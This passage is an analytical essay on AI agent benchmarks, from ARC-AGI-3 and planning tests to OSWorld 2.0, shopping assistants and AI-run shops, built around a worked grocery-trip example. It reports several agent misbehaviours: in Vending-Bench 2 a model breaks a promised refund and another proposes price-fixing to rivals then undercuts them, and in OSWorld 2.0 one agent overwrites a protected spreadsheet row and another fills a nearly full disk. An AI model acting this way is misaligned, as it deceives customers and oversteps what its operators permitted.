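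GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and 99.9% on the same day with different software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Faisal gives the new model's scores, and those of two rivals, from ARC Prize's 4 December results.

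| Reported (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after AI systems learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that they did not. Systems that search blindly still need far more moves than people. Frontier models' results are closer to all-or-nothing, and a model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

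AI systems can therefore now learn an unfamiliar task from a small amount of practice, at least in games like these. The games are a favourable case because the same move in the same position always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes the subject of that benchmark as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas.

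### What the harness contributes

A model usually reasons privately before it replies. In the Standard harness, it loses that reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses it when the record gets too long (compaction). OpenAI had already found that retaining the reasoning and enabling compaction tripled GPT-5.6's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

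The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people for testing whether a system can work out a new game, because it preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and human testers could also remember their thoughts between moves. Constantin (2026) is more sceptical, as her title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* suggests, but both of Astra's runs used the same weights, and preserving a model's reasoning doesn't supply it with the rules of a game. The Standard harness treats all companies alike and tests whether a model can pick out what it will need later and write it down. GPT-6 Astra often couldn't, though some of its notes were compact, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

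In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. If there was no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, most of the gain there must have come from how the adapter handles the rest of the record.

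Other harnesses contribute more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on its own on the 25 public games and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's software, where agents stored what they learned as programs that simulate the game. A harness can also include strategies that its designers worked out themselves. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses while they could see only three of the games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game outside those three, but on another game outside the three, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness designed around particular games is a poor guide to general ability.

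It also concluded that the models could see the grids well enough. *DiG-bench* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It recreates the logic of five public games in short lines of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The preview version of that model had scored 0.40% on the hidden games in March. The two sets of games aren't exactly equivalent, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Text also takes up much less of the context window than a series of frames with 4,096 cells each, so it may have helped the model remember the game as much as see it. Either way, the March scores understated how well the model could infer hidden rules.

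The score's main omission is computation. GPT-6 Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 hidden games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost about twenty times as much.

### Can training buy the score?

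ARC Prize has found evidence that models train on its puzzles. The files for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This suggests that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the public puzzles are widely available online.

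Test makers usually keep the puzzles secret so that a model can't memorize the answers, but a developer can get around this without seeing any of them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something in the training data. According to the paper, something like this probably happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

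For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore published 25 deliberately easy games and kept hidden 110 harder ones whose rules have little in common with the public games. Half of the hidden games are for the competition. The other half are for testing commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. The designers also compared games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

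ARC Prize says that the hidden games make memorization impossible. Hiding the games guards well against leaked solutions, but less well against training on similar games, because a company could build thousands of its own games with unexplained rules and train a model on those. ARC Prize says it tries to discount gains from this kind of training, but it can inspect a harness much more easily than a company's training data. The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months could reflect better general reasoning, a lot of practice on similar games, or both.

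How much this matters depends on how far the skill extends. A model that has practised on thousands of varied games and can then play new ones as efficiently as a person has learned how to learn games. That is more than local generalization, but the model still might not be able to handle a new job. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims that AI systems reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback on their answers, whereas people don't need that knowledge to reason well. If Astra had no special training, its scores are evidence against that claim, because the games require hardly any knowledge. If Astra had a great deal of special training, its scores are consistent with the claim. In both cases, the games provide exact feedback, since a level is either cleared or not.

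The competition allows systems to be designed specifically for the test, and its entries give an idea of what such targeting can achieve. Tufa Labs won a trial competition on three hidden games in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which moves would change the picture. In December 2026 it won the full competition with 72.56%. These are good results, but they are weak evidence of what the same systems could do elsewhere.

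### Altered games

Changing a game that the system can already play is a more direct test for memorization. If the system has learned the rules, it should be able to handle a new layout and detect when a rule has changed. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tried this with a system built on Claude Opus 5. The system starts each game with no stored rules and writes them in Lean as it plays, so that software can check them against what happened.

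In one game the researchers changed the layouts but not the rules, and the system's model of the rules correctly predicted the next arrangement of tiles in all 4,160 cases. A list of memorized layouts could not have produced this result. In another game they changed what a click does, so that it affected 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the old model correctly rejected all 4,031 of the resulting moves as inconsistent with its rules.

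This is evidence about the rules the system had already written down. The system did not have to play the altered games from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly it would have replaced the broken rule. The system also scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games, but in 22 games the scored runs came after other sessions, so those scores don't measure a first encounter. All 25 games had also been public for months, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that newer models may recognize a public game from its appearance or the way it responds, even when the tester removes its name. The paper treats near-perfect scores on these games as evidence only that the public set has become too easy.

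A better test would have AI systems and people play the same hidden game, change its rules halfway through, and count the moves each player needs to recover. This would resemble everyday tasks such as supermarket shopping, where people usually discover a rule change partway through.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Counting moves measures what a player learns during the game, but not what it learned beforehand. Including that earlier learning greatly changes the comparison with people.

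A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a fairly generous estimate, has heard about 100 million by age fourteen. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much text their frontier models train on, but Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child has heard.

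The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words. The best models handle much of English grammar, so learning that much grammar doesn't seem to require trillions of words. Their knowledge and reasoning are still far below a fourteen-year-old's.

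Yann LeCun often compares how people and machines learn to drive. He says a teenager can learn in about twenty hours, whereas companies building driverless cars have used many millions of miles of driving. Many learners need more than twenty hours, but even a hundred hours is far less driving than those companies have used. OpenAI Five similarly had 45,000 years of practice at one video game.

### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

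One reply is that the teenager didn't start from nothing either. By the first driving lesson, they have spent sixteen years watching things move, judging distances and sitting in the back of cars. Before that, evolution shaped the eyes and brain for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, the twenty hours should be compared with the last few examples in a model's context window, and everything earlier with pretraining.

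Evolution does contribute to human learning, but the size of the genome limits how much. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, over a thousand times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on nearly as much knowledge as a trained network stores, but it could have passed on a very good way of learning and a few useful expectations about objects and other people. The nearest equivalent in AI is the work of the engineers who design the network and its training method. Comparing the number of words that people and models learn from leaves out both contributions.

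Childhood makes more of a difference, because words are a small part of what a child takes in. If each eye sends the brain about a megabyte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received some 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. A model trained on fifteen trillion tokens of text has received about 60 trillion bytes, so by this count the child has had more data. But most visual data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well. The quantity of visual data therefore can't explain why children learn efficiently, although acting on the world and observing the results may.

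The reply therefore works for driving but much less well for language, where people do seem to learn far more from each sentence than models do. That advantage matters a great deal when there is little to learn from, as in a newly invented branch of mathematics or a town market whose customs nobody has written down, but it matters little in calculus, which has an enormous written record, or in grid games that a developer can generate by the million. When material is scarce, a frontier model has to rely on what it can transfer from other fields and what it can learn during the task.

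## Planning and carrying out a grocery trip

Many people have found language models poorly suited to planning and carrying out a grocery trip, although shopping also has an enormous written record that should help, including recipes, price lists and household advice. In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, the blogger amistrongeryet quotes Jack Morris's remark that AI might settle the Riemann hypothesis before he could rely on it to plan a weekend in Boston. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has since announced a proof that he found with Claude. Whether AI still can't be relied on for the weekend depends on how much of it counts as planning.

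In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses this definition, which also applies to shopping.

- A *state* is everything relevant about the world at one moment, such as where the shopper is, what time it is, what is in the bag and how much money is left.
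- An *action* changes the state. It has preconditions, which must be true before the shopper can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards.
- The *goal* is a condition on the final state.
- A *constraint* is a condition that must hold the whole way through.

If f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, then a plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ starting from state s₀ produces the states s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state where it is taken, every state satisfies the constraints, and the last state meets the goal.

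A shopper can work all of this out before leaving home. *Executing* the plan means taking the actions, which can go wrong even when the plan is valid, for instance if the shopper picks up the wrong jar. *Revising* the plan is necessary when the actual state differs from the predicted one. The shopper has to notice the difference and plan again from the actual state.

### A trip with numbers

Suppose it is 5 pm and a family of four needs ingredients for three dinners: chicken curry with rice, pasta with pesto, and vegetable omelettes. They have £26, one child is allergic to cashews, and the food has to be home by 6.30. Vegetables cost £6 at the greengrocer, which closes at 5.30, and £9 at the supermarket, which closes at 8. Only the supermarket sells the rest, which comes to £18.50: chicken for £7, rice for £2, curry paste for £2, pasta for £1.50, eggs for £3 and a cashew-free pesto for £3.

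Buying everything at the supermarket would cost £27.50, which is too much. Using both shops would cost £24.50. The order of the shops also matters because of the time the walks and the shopping take.

| | Supermarket first | Greengrocer first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave home | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reach the first shop | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Leave the first shop | 5.40 | 5.20 |
| Reach the second shop | 5.50, closed | 5.30 |
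| Leave the second shop | – | 5.55 |
| Home | – | 6.10 |

"Buy vegetables at the greengrocer" has three preconditions: the shopper is there, has at least £6, and has arrived before 5.30. A shopper who goes to the supermarket first gets to the greengrocer too late, so a valid plan must put the greengrocer first.

At 5.40 the shopper finds that the cashew-free pesto is out of stock. They have £20 left and need £15.50 for everything else, so they can spend £4.50 on a sauce. A similar pesto costs £2.50 but contains cashews. Another cashew-free brand costs £5. Tinned tomatoes and garlic cost £2 and are the only option that is both safe for the allergy and within budget. Fresh tomatoes from the greengrocer would also have worked, but the shop closed at 5.30. The final bill is £23.50.

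Most people would make this change without thinking of it as planning, but it requires noticing that the product is missing, remembering an allergy that nobody has mentioned since leaving home, and redoing the arithmetic. Software that just substitutes the most similar product would pick the jar with cashews.

Discounts make the problem harder. If the supermarket offered the family £4 off any bill over £25, buying everything there would cost £23.50, a pound less than using both shops, and the greengrocer's closing time would no longer matter. The shopper can only discover this by pricing whole baskets, because no single item is cheaper than under the two-shop plan. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test from the online retailer JD.com, has 291 tasks in which an agent must fill a basket within a budget and use coupons.

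### How small errors add up

A grocery trip might take twenty steps, from checking the cupboards to putting the eggs in the fridge. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole trip succeeds with probability p²⁰. That is about 67% when p is 98% and about 90% when p is 99.5%.

Correcting mistakes changes the result a great deal. If the shopper catches and repairs a share r of their errors, the chance of success becomes

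(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))²⁰

With p at 98% and r at 75%, the formula again gives 90%. Catching three out of four mistakes is as good as making a quarter as many. People constantly rely on catching mistakes, as when they forget the eggs, remember at the till and go back. The formula is only a rough guide, because errors tend to come in clusters and some can't be repaired, such as failing to check the label before the child eats the cashews.

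### Writing the plan

Language models used to be bad at planning, even when they didn't have to carry out the plan. In 2023 the standard test was PlanBench, whose best-known puzzles involve rearranging stacks of blocks. According to Corrêa and colleagues, these puzzles have at most five blocks and can be solved in sixteen steps or fewer. Models could not solve such puzzles reliably, and failed almost completely when researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings.

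The best scores on PlanBench are now close to the maximum. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, a small and cheap model, averaged 97% on four PlanBench task sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but within a pipeline built around a formal planning language it scored 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth.

Corrêa and colleagues wrote a much harder test, with 360 new tasks in eight domains. One domain had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. They gave the models no tools and checked each plan with a validation program. For comparison, they gave classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan, up to half an hour per task. They then repeated the test with random names.

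| Tasks solved out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the type of puzzle despite the random names, so its training data may have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with normal names. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't account for most of the score. The model's performance is still uneven, as it solved 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while the best planner solved 34. It also needs far more computation than a classical planner, which often finishes in seconds on one processor core. Any valid plan counted as a solution, however wasteful, whereas a family on a budget wants a cheap one.

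TravelPlanner, from 2024, is closer to everyday life. An agent looks things up in six travel databases and writes an itinerary for several days. *TREK* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, cites a final pass rate of just 0.6% for GPT-4-Turbo on TravelPlanner. The measure is strict because, according to *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), an itinerary passes only if it meets every requirement the traveller stated, such as the budget or a ban on flights, and every unstated common-sense requirement. Ten itineraries that each satisfy nine out of ten requirements would meet 90% of the requirements but have a final pass rate of zero. The cashew pesto would make a grocery plan fail in the same way, by breaking a single requirement.

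*TriFlow* (2025) reports a final pass rate of 91.1% on 180 TravelPlanner tasks, falling to 80% on the hard ones. It used GPT-4o, a model released only months after GPT-4-Turbo, so most of the improvement must have come from the harness, which gathers the facts, drafts a plan, and then checks and repairs the draft in up to eight rounds.

AI can now plan a trip like the weekend in Boston, as long as the facts are in a database and the requirements are explicit. In these tests, a restaurant listed as open in the database is always open, but a real traveller might find it closed.

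### Carrying out a plan on a screen

An agent that orders food online has to work through menus, forms and pop-ups. OSWorld tests this kind of work on a real desktop. Its original tasks take a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of them in the revised version of the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and an old report. The agent looks at screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard. In some tasks it receives a message partway through that changes what it should do, and in some it needs to ask a simulated user for missing information.

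Opus 4.8 did best in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks at a cost of about $72 each. GPT-5.5 completed 13% for about $25 each. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit. Later results should be compared with the matching figure, since a newer system that scores 50% with partial credit has not improved on Opus 4.8. Comparisons also depend on which models act as the grader and the simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which lets an agent type commands as well as click, uses a Qwen model for both, whereas the original test used Claude. Several stronger models have come out since June, so the 20.6% result is better evidence of what goes wrong than of the present limit.

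Task length explains part of the failure rate. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, needed an average of 318 steps per task and completed 13.9% of tasks. If every step were equally likely to fail, its success rate per step would be 99.4%. But at that rate it should complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of tasks shorter than that. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only one in nine was also easy for the agents.

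*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents dropped requirements from their instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they could have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. It attributes few of the failures to clicking or coding. In one task, the agent fills in purchase orders while colleagues send new rules by chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet, while Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed an approval. Such messages require a change of plan, as an empty shelf does on a grocery trip, but the agents mostly continued with the old plan. They spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own mistakes, so r in the formula above was probably low.

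The agents also did damage that nobody had thought to forbid. One agent downloaded 372 MB of audio files even though it had detected that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left.

### Ordering real groceries

Choosing a product is hard for an agent when the customer has many requirements. For *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 35 experts wrote realistic requests about products sold on the open web. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini-3-Pro 15.82%. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. The errors included failing to check every requirement, mishandling contradictory product information and not accounting for safety risks.

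A weekly grocery order is easier, since most families keep buying the same things. In *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, a journalist at the French technology site Clubic gave ChatGPT a list of brands and quantities, with screenshots, and had it fill an online basket at the supermarket Carrefour. The journalist told it not to make substitutions. On its first attempt, ChatGPT left out several products that were unavailable or had no exact match, so the journalist told it to use another branch. The finished basket contained no errors. The job took half an hour, including writing the instructions and confirming the order. The journalist estimated that doing it by hand would have taken twenty minutes, but was free to work while ChatGPT shopped.

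ChatGPT carried out a plan that the journalist had made. The journalist had already decided what to eat and had a usable list, so the preparation took less than five minutes. The journalist estimated that writing the list from scratch would have increased this to at least 15 minutes, not counting trips to the cupboard to check what was left. The journalist also revised the plan when products were missing. The ban on substitutions prevented the cashew mistake by taking the decision away from ChatGPT.

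Paying is a separate problem. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, found that both assistants got his order right on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, but differed at the checkout. In the same month, Bernstein, an investment research firm, tested five assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. None of them could buy a carton of milk, according to Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (2026), which names payment as the main weakness and says that the assistants also often misread prices. The two results are compatible if the assistants can fill a basket but can't reliably complete the purchase. Many people wouldn't want an assistant to pay for them, and Clubic's journalist had forbidden ChatGPT to do so.

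Good stock information is also hard to get, and the companies that have it don't always share it. Instacart has connected its service to ChatGPT and Claude, but in September 2026 it launched its own assistant, Clementine. Ryan Hamburger, its chief commercial officer, says in Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own* that the company does not give OpenAI the same level of data as it gives Clementine, because the data is a competitive advantage. Even a very capable model will send the family to an empty shelf if its stock information is a day old and the item has since sold out. According to PYMNTS's *Instacart’s Clementine AI Turns One Message Into a Grocery Cart*, accurate stock records matter more in this market than the cleverest AI.

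### Running a shop for months

A shopkeeper does much the same work as a grocery shopper, but over months, ordering goods, watching prices and dealing with whatever fails to arrive. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates this work in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. Suppliers sometimes cheat, deliveries fail and customers want refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end.

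TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a later test, in which models ran competing machines and could email one another. Because competition changes the task, this figure does not show how much better Opus 5 would do alone. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. That is nearly eight times Opus 4.6's balance, but it was calculated, not measured by having a person play for a year.

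Some of the profit came from behaviour that a real shop could not get away with for long. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar but didn't pay it. In the competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also run real shops. In Project Vend, which they made public in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the stock and prices of a snack fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which weeks with a loss became rare. This phase used newer models and better tools, which let the model see what it had paid for each item, for instance. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make the model follow a procedure, which required it to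 look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

A second AI agent, added as a manager to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model and so shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. People still had to stock the shelves, make the purchases and sort out awkward situations. The two agents were about to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

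Within a year, the office fridge had led to AI-run shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, orders the stock, sets the prices and plans the shifts. Human staff greet the customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

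After five months, Luna had a little over $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Its pricing probably contributed to the loss, since it was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But the lease costs $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over that period, so if the rent comes out of the same budget, a human manager might have lost money too. Without a similar shop run by a human, the loss is weak evidence of how Luna compares with people.

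Luna's supervision of the staff is more revealing, because the agent could write a sensible attendance policy and apply it when somebody pointed to it, but did not check on its own whether the staff were following it. Luna eventually recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it had forgotten the policy. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that the problem went on for months, until Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies. In July, after the dismissal, an employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

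### Which parts of the trip work

Given the prices and opening times, a frontier model could write the family's plan, including the order of the shops. It could also fill an online basket from an exact list, though the only evidence for this is a few journalists' tests, and a person should still check the basket before paying. Whether it can complete the purchase depends as much on what shops and customers allow as on the model's ability. If somebody tells a current model that the pesto has run out and repeats the budget and the allergy, it will very probably suggest the tomatoes. Current models are unreliable at detecting the problem unprompted in the middle of a long job, when the allergy was mentioned hundreds of steps earlier. Carrying the bags home from an ordinary shop still requires a person, or a better robot than those now on sale.

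### A missing world model or missing plumbing

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts the state of the world after an action. In the notation above, a world model is an estimate of f. A system with a good world model can predict where each plan would lead before it acts, and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. LeCun doubts that a system can learn such a model from text, which leaves out most of what happens when people handle things.

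Alexandr Wang thinks models now lack know-how, plumbing and experimentation, but not intelligence. By plumbing he means practical infrastructure, which for a shopper would include access to payment systems and stock records. He bases this view partly on what happened in programming. In his account, as Raj reports it, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition in December 2024, when models still lacked the context and practical knowledge for most jobs. Developers then worked on those gaps, and the models became useful programmers and general assistants. Wang expects the same to happen in other fields.

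If LeCun is right, systems should fail mainly where they have to foresee the effects of their actions, and better tools should not help much. But if Wang is right, better tools, data and procedures should improve a model sharply, even though its weights stay the same.

The planning results count against a strong version of LeCun's view. A 200-step plan is valid only if the model correctly accounts for how each step affects the later ones, and frontier models produced such plans in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. Those prompts included the rules, but in the ARC-AGI-3 games the best systems worked out the rules by playing. Some harnesses had the model write a program that simulated the game, and such a program is a world model. LeCun could fairly answer that both settings are tidy worlds with discrete moves, and that predicting how a full bag will behave when one handle tears is a different problem.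 Tests on a screen can't show whether these systems could make that kind of prediction.

The rest of the evidence supports Wang's view well. A better harness accounts for most of the improvement on TravelPlanner. Payment and stock data limit grocery assistants in ways that greater intelligence would not fix. Project Vend became profitable with more tools and stricter procedures, but the models changed at the same time, so the effects cannot be separated. The model still matters, however. In Vending-Bench 2, the best of the three models earned more than twice as much as the worst in the same simulated business.

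OSWorld 2.0 is harder for both views to explain. The agents' picture of the current situation was wrong or out of date. They had access to the chat, the spreadsheet and the bank records, so the usual kind of missing connection doesn't explain their failures, and they didn't mainly mispredict what a click would do. To predict the next state, a system needs both f and the right s. Even a perfect f gives the wrong answer if s still contains a jar that sold out an hour ago. Corrêa and colleagues supplied s in full at the start, and only the plan changed it, whereas a shopper has to keep s up to date.

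The harness may be able to do part of the work of keeping s up to date. It could store the allergy and the budget in a list and show the list to the model before every purchase, or refuse to submit an order until the model had checked it. Such measures resemble the procedures that worked in Project Vend. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list and recognise when a new message changes it. If the harness's designer has to do that for each new job, the system has not become much more general.

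An agent's failure on one OSWorld task fits both views equally well. The agent tries to close an advertisement that drifts across a travel site, but misses because the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent would need either a better world model, to predict where the advertisement will be, or a shorter delay between seeing the screen and clicking.

Training the model to be helpful probably also caused some of the shopkeeping failures. Anthropic suspects that it caused many of the problems in Project Vend, because it led the model to treat customers as a friend would. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, also mentions tests in which more ruthless models earned more. An AI shopkeeper that gives away stock may correctly predict that it will lose money, but give it away anyway because training has given it other priorities. Neither a world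 model nor a better stock system would change those priorities.

Wang's explanation also needs limits before it can be tested, because almost any failure can be blamed on missing know-how afterwards. An experimenter could give an agent full access to stock and payment in a simulated supermarket, leave its weights unchanged, and add one kind of help at a time. If a continuously corrected list of current facts removed most of the failures, the agent's problem would be keeping track of s. If the agent improved only when it could first try each action in a simulator, that would support LeCun. The experimenter could test for missing know-how by giving the agent a manual written by experienced shoppers.

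## Transferring a plan to another country

A manual written by experienced shoppers in Leeds would be partly wrong in Germany. Suppose that a month after the shopping trip with the missing pesto, the family of four spends a week in Cologne and wants the same three dinners.

| Part of the plan | Leeds | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £26 | About €30 |
| Units | Grams, but often pints for milk | Grams and litres |
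| Word for the allergen | Cashew nuts | Cashewkerne |
| Sundays | Most supermarkets open | Almost all shops closed |
| Payment | Cards almost everywhere | Only cash in some small shops |
| Empty drink bottles | Into the recycling | Back to the shop for a deposit |

The rest of the plan still works. The goal is still three dinners, the allergy still rules out cashews, and a shop still has to be open when the shopper gets there. Both countries make manufacturers highlight allergens in the list of ingredients, so looking for bold type is useful in Cologne too. In the notation used for the first trip, the goal and constraints are the same, but the starting state and some of the preconditions and effects are different. A shopper who copies the plan unchanged may go out on a Sunday and find the shops closed.

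### Positive, negative, near and far transfer

Transfer is an effect of earlier learning, so measuring it requires a comparison. One group does both tasks, and a similar group does only the second. If people who skipped the first task make n₀ errors on average in the second, and people who did both make n₁, then

transfer = (n₀ − n₁) ÷ n₀

Transfer can be measured in mistakes or in hours of practice. If newcomers to shopping make eight mistakes in Cologne and people who first shopped in Leeds make five, there is *positive transfer* of 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%. If the people from Leeds make ten mistakes because they keep relying on English opening hours, there is *negative transfer* of −25%.

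The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) illustrates negative transfer with the water-jar puzzles of Luchins and Luchins. Someone with jars of 21, 127 and 3 litres can measure out 100 litres by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. After several puzzles of this kind, many people use the same method to get 20 litres from jars of 23, 49 and 3. It works, but they overlook the easier way of filling the 23-litre jar and pouring off 3 litres.

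Transfer is *near* if the two tasks are alike and *far* if they are not. Shopping at another branch of the same supermarket takes near transfer. A hospital manager makes a far transfer by scheduling operations around whichever laboratory closes first, because planning a shopping trip around a greengrocer's closing time once worked. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, distinguish nine dimensions along which transfer can vary, and think it is a mistake to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer. The Cologne trip is near the Leeds trip in subject, but far from it in place and fairly far in time.

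### Already knowing the second country

As with the Lisbon plan, a frontier model could probably plan the Cologne trip well from its pretraining alone, just as someone who grew up in Cologne could plan it from what they already know. If the model makes one mistake whether or not it has a record of the Leeds trip, transfer is zero.

Models know some countries much better than others. Myung and colleagues (2024) tested this with *BLEnD*, a set of questions about everyday life, including food and holidays, in 16 countries and regions. On questions with short written answers, GPT-4's accuracy differed by up to 57 percentage points between cultures, and models generally did best on cultures with a large presence online. Newer models may have smaller gaps. A wrong answer about what Ethiopians eat for breakfast is not a failure of transfer, since nobody could work it out from knowing what the English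 eat. But a good plan for a well-documented country is weak evidence of transfer, because the model may already know that country well.

A clean test therefore needs conventions that appear nowhere in the training data. An experimenter could invent two countries and generate their rules at random just before the test. In the first, shops might close every fifth day, set prices per 700 grams, and take payment before customers collect their food. The second would keep some of these rules and change others. One copy of the model would shop in the second country with a record of its trip to the first, and another without one. A third would get a record of an unrelated job of the same length, to check whether any practice with the tools helps. People would do the same trips under the same conditions.

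Such a test would isolate what the first trip adds. The model would keep its general knowledge of shops, as it should, because people have that knowledge too.

### How often people transfer a solution

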